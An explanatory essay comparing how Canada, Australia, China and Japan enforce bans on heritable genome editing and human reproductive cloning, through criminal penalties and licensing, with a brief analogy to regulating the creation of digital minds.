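# Criminal bans and regulatory gatekeeping: how laws against heritable genome editing and human cloning are enforced, and what they suggest for the design of digital minds

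## What do these laws forbid, and what are the two ways of enforcing them?

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and then using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child's descendants can inherit the change. Human reproductive cloning means bringing to birth a person with nearly the same nuclear DNA (the DNA in a cell's nucleus, which is almost all of it) as someone living or dead. Many countries forbid both, but by different means. Canada, Australia and China threaten offenders with prison, and Japan will from 2027. Britain works mainly through an authority that licenses fertility clinics. In the United States, no federal statute makes either practice a crime, but Congress stops the drug regulator from accepting applications to try heritable editing in people. These laws are also a precedent for how a government could forbid the making of certain kinds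 of digital minds, which are possible computer systems with experiences or interests of their own.

### The two technologies and their neighbours

The best-known editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen site, and the cell's repair of the cut produces the change. Hunt reported in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (CNN, July 2026) that the tool worries embryologists because, in several studies of human embryos, the cut led to large unintended changes, possibly even the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer version, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli's at Columbia have used it on human embryos in the laboratory, and both found that it made chromosomal damage less likely. They also found off-target changes (edits to genes they had not targeted) and mosaicism, where only some of the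 embryo's cells carry the intended edit.

Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child. A regulator can let a company test a new drug on a few volunteers before deciding whether to approve it, but the first human trial of heritable editing would itself violate the bans.

Cloning usually begins with somatic cell nuclear transfer. A technician replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, then prompts the egg to develop as if sperm had fertilised it. An embryo placed in a uterus may then grow to birth, as Dolly the sheep did in 1996. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, reported that people on both sides of the ethical argument mostly agree that the poor success rate in animals and the risks to mother and child make a human attempt unethical for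 now.

Cloning repeats a genome and editing alters one, so a law against cloning does not automatically cover editing. South Africa's National Health Act, for example, forbids manipulating genetic material for the purpose of "the reproductive cloning of a human being". Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, read this as leaving heritable editing lawful in principle, because an edited child is genetically unique. But the Act's definition of cloning refers to the "reproduction" of a human being, and Soni (2024), in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, pointed out that a court reading "reproduction" in its everyday sense would have to treat editing as unlawful too.

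Cloning laws have a similar weakness. Langlois noted that most of them name nuclear transfer, so newer techniques escape them. *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, summarised a remedy suggested by Bernard Lo, who chaired the standards group of California's stem cell programme, and his co-authors. Their rule would forbid anyone to implant in a human or animal uterus an entity that can develop into a whole organism and is nearly genetically identical to a person who exists or has existed, however that entity was made.

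Somatic gene therapy differs from heritable editing because it changes a patient's body cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. American regulators approved the first two gene therapies for sickle cell disease in 2023, and in 2025 doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a rare and dangerous metabolic disorder. Soni observes that such treatments are largely uncontroversial. However, a treated patient can still pass the original mutation to a child, which is one reason people give for wanting heritable editing.

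The other related practice is embryo research without a pregnancy. Scientists may edit or clone a human embryo to study it or take stem cells from it, without ever placing it in a uterus. Countries that allow such research usually stop it at 14 days, about when the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears. This limit goes back to Britain's Warnock Committee. But for people who hold that human life begins at fertilisation, a cloned research embryo is already a cloned human being. This disagreement prevented a worldwide cloning treaty. From 2001 the United Nations General Assembly debated a binding ban on reproductive cloning. Some states feared that banning only reproductive cloning would endorse research cloning, and others refused to give up research cloning. In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions,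 against cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", a phrase each state can interpret as it likes.

### From eggs and sperm to a birth

How well a ban works depends on how likely someone is to notice a breach, so it helps to ask who is present at each step of the process.

Heritable genome editing and human cloning both start with eggs. A woman takes hormone injections for a week or two so that several eggs ripen together, and a doctor then collects them with an ultrasound-guided needle, usually while she is sedated. A nurse and an embryologist, the laboratory specialist who handles eggs and embryos, are normally present. The procedure creates records, including prescriptions, scans, consent forms and a bill. Sperm is far easier to get, and collecting it creates far fewer records.

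An embryologist puts eggs and sperm together in a dish, or injects a single sperm into each egg. Cloning uses nuclear transfer instead of fertilisation. One or two people do this work, and the record is the laboratory's own log of what happened to each egg.

Any editing happens at about the same moment, and it is the hardest step for an outsider to see. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* (Araki and Ishii, 2014) discusses injecting the editing molecules into the embryo while it is still a single cell. A skilled person with a microscope can do this quickly and alone. The traces are orders for reagents, notebook entries and perhaps a DNA test on a few cells taken from the embryo some days later. The person with the most reason to hide these traces holds all of them, and the reagents are ordinary supplies in laboratories around the world.

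Embryo transfer follows within about a week. An embryologist loads the embryo into a thin tube, and a doctor, often assisted by a nurse, passes the tube through the cervix and releases the embryo into the uterus. The clinic records which embryo it used, and in some countries must report the treatment to a national register. An edited embryo looks like any other, so a doctor who relies on the embryologist may not know that the embryo was edited.

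Transfer also changes the embryo's legal status. Thaldar and colleagues, writing about South Africa, argue that an embryo in a dish is an object that embryo-research law can govern, but that after transfer the law treats it as part of the pregnant woman, so anything done to it becomes research on her. Before transfer, the state can seize a dish or close a laboratory, but afterward it could stop the birth only by acting on the woman's body, which none of the systems compared here relies on.

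A woman pregnant with an edited or cloned embryo will probably see a midwife or an obstetrician, and she may do so in another country. Routine scans do not show an edit, and neither the hospital record of the birth nor the birth certificate mentions the child's genome. Someone who suspected cloning could compare the child's DNA with the supposed original's, but to find an edit they would need to know where to look, and ideally have the parents' DNA too. Once the child is born, the ban has failed in that case, even if the people responsible are punished.

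A chokepoint is a step that everyone must pass through to reach the forbidden result and that few enough people control for someone to watch it. Too many people can do the editing for anyone to watch it, and pregnancy and birth come too late. Embryo transfer is a chokepoint because no one can yet grow a child outside a uterus, and transfer takes trained staff, most of whom work in clinics that already answer to some authority. That is a good reason for most of these laws to target transfer. But a forbidden transfer looks the same as thousands of lawful ones, so detecting one depends on the few people who know whether the embryo was edited or cloned.

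### Punishing afterwards and refusing beforehand

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcing the law by the kind of sanction, when enforcement happens, and who carries it out. This scheme distinguishes criminal bans from regulatory gatekeeping well.

A criminal prohibition makes an act an offence and punishes it afterwards through police, prosecutors and courts. Panama's criminal code, for example, sets a prison term of two to six years for altering the human genotype for any purpose other than removing or reducing a genetic defect or serious illness, and a higher maximum for cloning. Nobody needs to approve or inspect anything for that provision to apply, and the authorities act on it when they learn of a case.

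Under regulatory gatekeeping, an activity may not start without permission from an authority, which can refuse, attach conditions, inspect and withdraw permission. The sanction is mostly the loss of something the applicant wants, and it can be imposed before any embryo exists. In practice, gatekeeping overlaps with criminal prohibition, because a licensing rule usually needs to be backed by an offence of acting without a licence. Otherwise, a person who never applies would face no penalty. However, a profession's own rules can carry a penalty even without a statute on the subject. Soni gives the example of a doctor who loses the licence to practise for ignoring good-practice guidelines, which are not law.

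Legislators who choose between the two also choose how easily the rule can change. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, made this point in *The Legal and Regulatory Context for Human Gene Editing* (2016), an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. A statute has the authority of elected representatives, but it is rigid, poor at nuance and sometimes impossible to remove. Regulation can follow the science in detail, but it moves decisions to unelected experts. Charo added that heavy control before a product reaches the market tends to drive out small firms. That is a real drawback for drugs, but a much smaller one for a practice the state wants nobody to enter.

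The simplest model of deterrence is a multiplication:

expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of punishment

The length of a sentence is a poor guide to how well it deters unless one also knows how often it is imposed. If a hypothetical law threatens ten years in prison and one offender in a hundred goes to prison, the expected penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 years. If a licensing body can only suspend a clinician for one year but catches half of those who break its rules, the expected penalty is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 years. Assuming a year in prison is no worse than a year's suspension, the licensing body's sanction deters five times as much. Someone who thought a year in prison more than five times as bad would fear the criminal law more. Even someone who thought the two equally bad would fear it more if the chance of prison rose above 5 per cent.

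Economists add that if an act does harm worth h and is punished with probability p, a fine of h/p makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Harm of $1,000 with a 25 per cent chance of punishment calls for a fine of $4,000; at 1 per cent it calls for $100,000. For a child with a damaged genome, h may be a lifetime of illness, perhaps repeated in the next generation, and no fine that a scientist could pay comes near h/p. This is the usual economic argument for prison. But prison terms are limited too, and the model assumes that people know the odds and see a small chance of ruin as no worse than a certain loss equal to its average. Those assumptions need testing against evidence of how researchers and would-be parents behave.

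### When to regulate in advance

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asked when society should set rules in advance and when it should let people act and make them pay for any harm. He named four factors that decide between the two. Liability has the advantage when private parties understand the risks better than an authority does, because the authority would write bad rules. If those who cause harm could not pay for it in full, or would probably never be sued, the threat of liability is too weak and regulation works better. Liability also generally costs less to administer, because courts act only after harm has happened, while a regulator has to be paid every year.

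There are strong reasons to regulate heritable editing rather than rely on lawsuits. Nobody could pay for the worst harm. Suits are also unlikely, because the person harmed did not exist at the time of the edit, may never learn of it, and may fall ill decades later from a cause that is hard to prove. The laboratory knows more about its own technique than the authority does, which counts against regulation, but a flat ban requires less of that knowledge than a rule on safe dosage would. Enforcement costs are modest where inspectors already visit fertility clinics and considerable where they don't.

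Shavell was comparing regulation with private lawsuits, so his argument applies only partly to criminal law. Prison can punish offenders who could not pay damages, and a prosecutor can act without a plaintiff. But offenses can still be hard to detect, and when the only clear traces of an act are in one laboratory's notebooks, that is a bigger problem than the offender's inability to pay. His earlier *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) also gives a reason to consider using both regulation and liability. In that model, regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability falls short because people may escape suit or be unable to pay, so each can cover part of what the other misses.

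Who watches for violations is a separate question. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) studied laws that make private parties liable for misconduct they neither commit nor profit most from, but can disrupt "by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the standard case. In a fertility clinic, the equivalents are the doctor who performs the transfer, the embryologist, the clinic's owner and perhaps the supplier of reagents. A licence makes them more dependable by giving them something of their own to lose, so a public authority can use licensing to turn the staff of every clinic into private gatekeepers.

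Gatekeeping has known faults. Gatekeepers, such as clinics, often depend on fees from the people they are supposed to refuse. Gatekeeping also fails if the wrongdoer is the doctor or can find a more willing one elsewhere.

### How many countries have a ban

The broadest survey of the rules on editing, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), looked at 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a co-author of the survey reports that 78 countries had a policy on editing for reproduction. Of these, 70 prohibited it outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and three had policies too unclear to classify. None permitted it. By contrast, 56 of the 96 countries had no policy on editing embryos without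 a pregnancy, while 19 prohibited it, four prohibited it with exceptions, 11 permitted it and six were unclear.

Two of the four surveyors work at the Center, an advocacy group that wants the prohibitions kept, and they presented the result as near-consensus. That is true among countries with a policy, but 28 of the 106 had none on reproductive use, and "prohibit" covers very different things. When a critic questioned the survey's method, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), in *Response to Levrier*, replied that they had classified countries by a close reading of the texts and had not tried to predict what courts or legislatures might do with them. That is a fair way to run a survey, but it reveals little about enforcement. Baylis and colleagues' *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, which reproduce the texts, list the United States as a prohibiting country because of a condition in a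 spending law, and the Democratic Republic of Congo because of research-ethics guidelines. The exceptions can also be wide. Colombia's law sets a penalty of one to five years in prison for genetic manipulation but exempts treatment and research that aim to relieve suffering, which seems to cover most of the medical uses that supporters of heritable editing have in mind.

An older count is more relevant here because it separates bans in legislation from bans in guidelines, which are easier to amend and harder to enforce. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that Araki and Ishii sorted 39 countries in 2014 and found 25 with a ban in legislation, four with a ban in guidelines only, nine ambiguous and one restrictive. China and Japan were among the four. China added criminal penalties after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018. Japan's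 parliament passed its law in July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

South Africa's research ethics council adopted guidelines in May 2024 that opened a path to heritable editing research, including eventual clinical trials with the minister's approval, but repealed them in July 2025. In July 2026, Hunt still wrote of "the law in 70 countries". That figure probably comes from the 2020 survey, which counted 70 outright prohibitions, not all of them laws.

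The figures for cloning are older and less precise. The Center for Genetics and Society once put the number of countries with a national ban at about 60. In *Variations and voids*, Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) compared thirty countries and found no two with identical rules. Seven had no legislation, but they warned that this is not the same as having no regulation. Treaties add only limited protection. Langlois reported that by 2017 only 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified its protocol against human cloning. The Council's Oviedo Convention prohibits countries that join it from making heritable changes to the genome, but Charo noted that some countries ratify such treaties without ever passing laws to implement them.

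### Digital minds

Mind design means choosing a digital mind's motives, character or capacity for suffering by how one builds or trains it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any digital mind exists yet, or could. The parallel with edited and cloned children holds either way, because it concerns timing. In both cases, the act a government might want to forbid also creates the being it affects. Nobody is there beforehand to consent or complain, and afterwards the state cannot undo the act without destroying or altering the being it meant to protect. A ban therefore has to apply at some earlier step. Embryo laws could settle on one because every child still has to develop in a uterus, but software has no step as obvious. What criminal bans or regulatory gatekeeping could do for digital minds depends largely on whether building an AI system involves a step that every developer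 must go through, and on who controls it.

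## How do the criminal bans in Canada and Australia work?

Canada's ban is in section 5 of the federal *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2004). In 1989 the government set up a royal commission on reproductive technology, usually called the Baird Commission, and in 1995 the health minister called for a moratorium on nine reproductive practices. Parliament passed the Act in March 2004, after what *Human gene editing* (Knoppers, Isasi and colleagues, 2017) calls a decade of polarised debate. During that decade Dolly the cloned sheep was born and the Raelians, a religious movement, falsely claimed to have cloned a baby.

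York University's *Scaling Back the Federal Criminal Law Power* (2011) reports that the Act followed the commission's advice very closely. The commission had wanted a federal agency as well as a list of crimes, so Canada originally planned to combine criminal prohibition with regulatory gatekeeping. The Supreme Court removed most of the licensing in 2010, and since then Canada has relied mainly on criminal law to prevent cloning and heritable editing.

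### What the Act forbids

Section 5 forbids anyone to create a human clone "by using any technique", or to transplant one into a human being, an animal or an artificial device, which would include a future artificial womb. The Act defines a clone as an embryo whose double set of chromosomes comes from a single human being, foetus or embryo, living or dead, because someone manipulated human cells, genes or a laboratory embryo. Since this definition describes the result rather than a particular technique, Langlois's complaint that most cloning laws name nuclear transfer doesn't apply here, and a clone made from a reprogrammed skin cell would also be covered. Read literally, the definition also seems to cover splitting one laboratory embryo into twins, although that copies no existing person.

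The editing clause, section 5(1)(f), makes it an offence to alter the genome of a human cell or laboratory embryo so that the alteration is "capable of being transmitted to descendants". The clause does not cover somatic gene therapy.

Both offences are complete while the embryo is still in the dish, one step before the transfer that most other countries' laws target, so the police could in principle act before there is a pregnancy. But the law also applies to people who never intended a pregnancy. Bubela, Kleiderman and colleagues (2019), in *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, point out that the Act does not distinguish cloning to produce a child from cloning to obtain stem cells for a patient.

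The editing clause also has a gap. The cloning clause makes it a crime both to create a clone and to transplant one, but the editing clause mentions only the alteration. If someone edited an embryo abroad and shipped it to Canada, the clause's wording would not cover the doctor who transferred it to a patient there. A prosecutor might charge the doctor under the general law on taking part in an offence, but that is harder if the editing was lawful where it happened.

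Two further subsections apply to people who never handle an embryo. One forbids offering or advertising anything that section 5 prohibits, and the other forbids paying or offering to pay for it. A clinic that advertised edited babies would break the law even if it had no patients yet, and a couple would break it by offering the clinic money for one. These offences help the police because an advertisement or a bank transfer is much easier to find than an edit.

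Section 5 applies only to a person who acts "knowingly". A prosecutor would have to prove that an embryologist knew what they were doing to the embryo, and carelessness would not be enough. This is easy to prove for the scientist who does the editing, but the requirement matters more for other clinic staff. A doctor who transplants a clone believing it is an ordinary embryo commits no offence. That is fair, but it also means clinic staff have little legal reason to ask where an embryo came from.

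### Penalties and powers of inspection

Under section 60, a conviction on indictment, the procedure for serious crimes, carries a maximum of ten years in prison, a fine of $500,000, or both. A summary conviction, the quicker procedure, carries a maximum of four years, $250,000, or both. A court can also order the offender to avoid any activity that might lead to another offence. Parliament set the same maximums for paying a surrogate mother and for buying sperm or eggs, so it did not single out cloning or editing as worse.

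Under section 63, nobody can start a prosecution without the consent of the Attorney General of Canada, the federal government's chief law officer, so neither an activist nor a local prosecutor can bring a case against a laboratory on their own. This protects scientists from harassment, but it leaves the decision to enforce the law with one member of the federal cabinet.

The Act's inspection powers are weaker than its penalties. Inspectors may enter a workplace without a warrant to check compliance with only three sections, which cover donors' consent, the safety of donated sperm and eggs, and the reimbursement of expenses. Section 5 is not among them, so except in an emergency, inspectors need a warrant to search for evidence of cloning or editing, and getting one requires grounds for suspicion.

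Inspectors could still find evidence of a banned act indirectly. The consent rules cover every use of a laboratory embryo, so an inspector can visit an embryo laboratory to check the donors' paperwork and, while there, seize anything that gives reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken any part of the Act. An edited embryo would probably not stand out on such a visit, but a notebook or orders for editing reagents might.

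Two other provisions resemble gatekeeping more than criminal law. Section 44 allows the Minister of Health to order any reasonable measures needed to prevent a breach of the Act if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone is likely to commit one. Disobeying the order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Section 64 allows the minister to tell a professional body that one of its members has been charged, which could lead the body to consider the member's licence to practise. Both provisions depend on the minister finding out in time.

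The Act requires officials who seize a viable embryo to make reasonable efforts to preserve it. Anything else they do with it must follow the donor's consent or, if they cannot obtain consent, the regulations. The rule makes no exception for embryos made illegally, so the government could end up storing a cloned embryo that nobody may lawfully transplant.

### The 2010 Supreme Court reference

Canada's constitution of 1867 gives the federal Parliament power over criminal law, and the provinces power over hospitals, property and civil rights, and local matters. The original Act had a large regulatory part, which required anyone handling human sperm, eggs or embryos for certain purposes to have a federal licence and work in licensed premises. Quebec already regulated its own doctors and clinics, and its government objected that Parliament was using the criminal law as a pretext to run a health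 service.

Quebec tested this through a reference, in which a government asks a court for its opinion on a law without anyone being on trial. Quebec's Court of Appeal ruled against the challenged sections in 2008. The federal government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Canada issued *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* on 22 December 2010, about twenty months after the hearing.

The judges disagreed about the purpose of the challenged sections. Chief Justice McLachlin and three colleagues saw the Act as essentially a list of prohibitions, with licensing to make them work, and would have upheld all of it. They reasoned that the licensing requirements for handling embryos and for mixing human and animal genetic material supported the bans in section 5, because a risky experiment can raise moral concerns long before it produces a new form of life.

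Justices LeBel and Deschamps, with two others, would have struck down every challenged section. In their view, a criminal law needs more than a public purpose; it must suppress a real evil or protect a threatened interest. They reasoned that Parliament regarded cloning as reprehensible and fertility treatment as legitimate, so it could not make treatment a criminal matter by putting both in one statute. They also found that the prohibitions did not need the licensing system, because the moratorium and the early bills had contained only prohibitions.

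The other eight judges split evenly, so Justice Cromwell's conclusion on each challenged section became the Court's. The result is usually written 4-4-1, as in WeirFoulds' *Case Law Update*, a law firm's note on the case. Cromwell agreed with LeBel and Deschamps that the sections, taken together, regulated "virtually every aspect of research and clinical practice" in the field, and that this was a provincial matter. But he then considered each one separately and found that some did belong to criminal law, such as the rules on donors' consent and minimum age.

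| Part of the original Act | McLachlin and three others | LeBel, Deschamps and two others | Cromwell | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of donors, minimum age, reimbursement of expenses (sections 8, 9, 12) | valid | invalid | valid | stood, 5 to 4 |
| Licences to handle embryos, to mix human and animal genes, and for premises (sections 10, 11, 13) | valid | invalid | invalid | fell, 5 to 4 |
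| Collecting and managing medical information (sections 14 to 18) | valid | invalid | invalid | fell, 5 to 4 |
| Inspection and enforcement (sections 45 to 53) | valid | invalid | valid where they support a valid section | stood in part |

The bans on cloning and heritable editing are not in the table because Quebec's Attorney General conceded that sections 5 to 7, which contain them, were valid criminal law. All three groups of judges proceeded on that basis, so, as Bubela and colleagues note, the bans' validity rests on remarks the judges made in passing. Still, the judges who took the narrowest view of criminal law said that the absolute prohibitions could be connected to a risk of harm, so a new challenge on the same ground would probably fail.

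The bans could still be challenged on other grounds, because the reference decided only which level of government may legislate, not whether the bans violate the rights of researchers or patients. Bubela and colleagues compare such a challenge with the case of Kay Carter's daughter, who had helped her mother travel to Switzerland to end her life and feared prosecution in Canada. The daughter argued successfully that Canada's ban on assisted suicide was so broad that it infringed the constitutional right to life, liberty and security of the person. A couple carrying a serious genetic disease, or a scientist facing prison, could try the same argument against section 5, though Bubela and colleagues think few would because of the difficulty.

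The finding that the prohibitions can stand without the licences is sound constitutional law, since a crime can exist without a licensing office, but it is a much weaker account of how a ban works. Licensing would have given federal officials a list of the laboratories that handle embryos and a regular reason to visit them. After the ruling, Canada could still punish illegal cloning and editing, but it no longer had the system most likely to detect them.

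### After the ruling

The agency at the centre of the plan, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada, had existed since 2006. Without its main licensing powers, it had little left to do. In 2012 Parliament passed a statute repealing the sections that created it, and *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction*, an overview of assisted reproduction laws around the world, dates the closure of the federal programme to March 2013.

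The Minister of Health and Health Canada took over the remaining tasks. The minister now appoints the inspectors and can make enforcement agreements with the provinces or the police. Parliament also rewrote the old licensing section on sperm and eggs, which now requires clinics to test and screen donors to reduce the risk of transmitting disease. This safety rule does little to detect an edited embryo.

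Some researchers still have to ask permission under a national ethics policy, which binds institutions eligible for money from the three federal research councils. The policy repeats the Act's prohibitions, and a Stem Cell Oversight Committee reviews these institutions' projects on human embryonic stem cells and similar cells. A university that ignored the policy would risk its funding. Bubela and colleagues explain that a private company can stay outside the system if it takes no council money and has no university partner. Canadian gatekeeping is therefore strongest over university scientists, who already have the most to lose professionally from breaking the law.

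### A laboratory that edits embryos but never transfers them

Suppose a Canadian laboratory receives embryos left over from fertility treatment, with the donors' written consent. Nobody plans to use them to start a pregnancy. The laboratory's scientists edit a gene to learn why some pregnancies fail, watch the embryos for five days and destroy them. Has anyone committed a crime?

The argument that they have done so begins with the word "capable". The edit is in all or most of the embryo's cells, and if someone transferred the embryo, the resulting child could pass the edit on. The clause doesn't require anyone to intend this. The neighbouring bans on choosing an embryo's sex and on making embryos from the cells of other embryos support this reading, because they apply only to someone acting "for the purpose of creating a human being". Parliament evidently knew how to restrict a ban to reproduction,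 but it didn't restrict the editing ban this way.

Zubin Master, a Canadian bioethicist, argues the opposite in the BioTechniques article *Some CRISPR research is illegal in Canada*. He also relies on the word "capable", saying that a change to an embryo that will never be put into a woman is not actually going to reach a descendant. He adds that the legislators were worried about designer babies, which a laboratory that destroys its embryos does not create. Knoppers and colleagues reach a similar view, conceding that the ban "appears clear" but holding that research before implantation, within the Act's 14-day limit on keeping embryos, conforms to its spirit.

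The wider reading fits the text better. Master's interpretation comes close to replacing "capable of being transmitted" with "going to be transmitted", and a legislature that meant the second phrase could have written it. The best argument for his interpretation is that, under the wider reading, someone could face ten years in prison for an act that harms no future person, and courts are reluctant to stretch an unclear criminal law that far. Even the wider reading may not cover non-viable embryos, which cannot develop. Chinese scientists have edited such human embryos in the laboratory, and it is hard to see how a change in one is capable of being transmitted to anyone's descendants.

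No court has settled the matter, and the uncertainty deters researchers. BioTechniques reports that most are unwilling to risk prison. Erika Kleiderman, a lawyer at McGill University and one of Knoppers's co-authors, told the magazine that stem cell researchers were eager for change and that many had gone as far as they could in studying miscarriage and early development.

This is weak evidence, since it comes from people who want the law to change and are describing conversations with colleagues. If it is right, though, it complicates the simple multiplication model of deterrence. The chance of prison for laboratory editing in Canada has been close to zero, yet scientists seem to stay away. They answer to universities and ethics boards, and their careers depend on obeying the law, so a prohibition can deter them even if nobody enforces it. We can infer little from this about people willing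 to work in secret.

### The calls for reform

Knoppers and colleagues published their call for change in January 2017. They cited a 1982 report by the Law Reform Commission of Canada, which held that criminal law should be a last resort for seriously harmful conduct. They argued that a criminal ban on science is inflexible and stifles public debate. They asked Health Canada first for a guidance document on what the editing clause covers, and then for a revision of the Act.

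Their case for allowing laboratory research is strong, but it does not show that the ban on births should change, and some of their arguments fit that ban poorly. They may well be right that "criminal bans are not a suitable instrument to regulate scientific research". But starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is more than research, and a criminal ban limited to transferring such embryos would not restrict their laboratory work.

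The federal government declined to take up the subject. Health Canada was then preparing new regulations, mainly about donor safety and the reimbursement of expenses. The Center for Genetics and Society noted that Health Canada's consultation paper put any change to the editing ban outside the scope of those regulations, but that the department might return to the question later.

In December 2018, about two weeks after the news of He Jiankui's edited twins, twenty experts met officials in Ottawa to look for a more practical approach. Bubela and colleagues described the resulting proposal. Parliament would keep the Act's prohibitions but make exceptions for laboratory work on embryos up to 14 days, including editing and research cloning. A new national agency would oversee this research. The health minister could also permit individual patients to use experimental treatments that the Act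 now forbids, just as the minister can exempt supervised injection sites from the drug laws. Bubela and colleagues pointed out that Canada had already made exceptions to other criminal bans, for medical assistance in dying and for medicinal cannabis.

The government cannot do this alone, because its power to make regulations under the Act does not extend to section 5. Parliament would probably have to amend the statute. The Act required a parliamentary review within a few years, and both papers describe that review as long overdue.

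Kleiderman and Stedman (2019), in *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada*, thought that momentum for reform was building. The support they cited was mostly three papers by a small, overlapping group of authors (Knoppers and colleagues, Bubela and colleagues, and Knoppers with Kleiderman herself). Parliament has not changed the ban since. The Government of Canada's text of the Act as of 28 April 2026 still contains section 5 with no amendments noted, and its version of 26 May 2026 keeps the ten-year maximum. The last change to any part of the Act took effect in June 2020, and the laboratory in the example above is in the same legal position as in 2004.

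### Who has been prosecuted

As of July 2019, Bubela and colleagues knew of no legal action ever taken to enforce section 5, whether over cloned embryos, edited embryos or any other procedure on the list.

The only criminal charges they knew of under the Act were brought in 2013 against a woman who ran a fertility service, and against her company, for paying surrogate mothers and egg donors. Both pleaded guilty, so no judge wrote reasons explaining which payments the law allows, and Health Canada later had to start work on regulations to clarify this.

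This is only one case, but it illustrates how some offences are easier to detect than others. A business that arranges surrogacy has to make itself known to customers. It pays people, which leaves bank records, and several of those people know exactly what happened. Editing an embryo requires no advertising, and perhaps only one person needs to know about it. The offence that Canadian prosecutors managed to prove is much easier to detect than the ones they have never charged.

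An empty enforcement record under section 5 could mean that everyone has obeyed the law or that someone has broken it unnoticed. Obedience is more likely, because nobody has credibly shown that a human being can be cloned to birth, and editing embryos only became practical about a decade ago. But the record is no evidence that Canada would catch an offender, since nobody there has had to try.

### Australia's two Acts

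Australia also threatens offenders with prison, but it combines this with the kind of licensing that Canada lost. The crimes are set out in the *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*, which the Office of Parliamentary Counsel reissued with later amendments in September 2017. The *Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002* provides for the licences.

Australia's central cloning offence is intentionally placing a human embryo clone in the body of a human or an animal. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, compared with 10 in Canada. Proof that the clone could never have survived is no defence. This rule makes sense because a court does not have to decide whether the science would have worked.

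To commit the offence of heritable alteration, the accused must have altered a human cell so that descendants of the person whose cell it was could inherit the change. They must also have intended the change to be heritable. The maximum sentence is again 15 years. The intent requirement affects the problem raised in Canada about embryos that never leave the laboratory. A scientist who edits an embryo, studies it and destroys it knows that the change could be inherited, which is probably enough for the Canadian offence. In Australia, the scientist could argue that they never intended any descendant to inherit it. A prosecutor might reply that the scientist intended to make a heritable kind of change. The defence could therefore fail, but the Australian text supports it better than the Canadian text supports Master's reading.

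The Australian Act also closes the gap in the Canadian clause on editing. It classes embryos with a heritable alteration as prohibited embryos and makes placing one in a woman's body a separate offence. Recklessness is enough for that offence. A doctor could be guilty if they saw signs that a colleague had edited an embryo, realised there was a substantial risk of it, and transferred the embryo anyway without a good reason. This puts some of the burden of checking on the person who performs the transfer, the step that is hardest for an offender to avoid.

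The second Act regulates research. Anyone who wants to use surplus embryos from fertility treatment for research generally needs a licence from a committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council, the country's main public funder of medical research. Since a 2006 amendment, the committee can also license the creation of cloned embryos for research, which may be developed for no more than 14 days. It cannot license anyone to put these embryos in a woman's body. Doing work that requires a licence without one is a crime, so the threat of prison supports the licensing system as well as the outright bans. Inspectors can check that laboratories follow their licence conditions, and the committee reports regularly to Parliament on the licences it has granted.

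Bubela and colleagues list Australia's Embryo Research Licensing Committee among the foreign models for the agency they would like Canada to have. Such a committee also helps with enforcement. A laboratory with the skill to clone or edit human embryos will often have lawful reasons to work with them, and to do so it must identify itself to an official body and accept visits. The committee won't know about a laboratory that never applies, and Australia would then depend on the police, as Canada does.

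The combination works in Australia partly because the federal and state governments agreed on a common approach and passed corresponding laws, whereas Canada's federal government and Quebec went to court. The combination has also made Australia's ban easier to adjust. Since 2022, Australian law has allowed a licensed exception for mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA outside the cell's nucleus and can produce a heritable change. The Canadian Act has no licensing body that could supervise such an exception, so reformers there would first have to create one.

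## Why did China and Japan add criminal penalties to their guidelines?

In 2018, China and Japan both forbade researchers to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but only in guidelines that carried no penalties. China made the act a crime after the biophysicist He Jiankui ignored the guidelines and three edited children were born. Japan had no such case, but its government began considering a law the year after his announcement, and parliament passed one in July 2026.

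China's new crime covers only the transfer of an embryo, and administrative rules cover everything before it. Japan put the crime and a duty to notify the government of research plans in a single statute.

### The Chinese rules He broke

In December 2003 China's science and health ministries issued ethics guidelines for research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists could modify an embryo's genes in the laboratory and keep it for up to 14 days, but they could not place it in the reproductive system of a human or an animal. The guidelines also banned research on reproductive cloning. The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies*, a note on Chinese law written soon after He's announcement, points out that the guidelines contained no penalties.

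China also had a licensing system for fertility treatment. Under health ministry rules from 2001, only government-approved hospitals could offer it, and the technical standards attached to those rules forbade genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. A hospital that broke the rules faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,300, and its staff faced administrative punishment.

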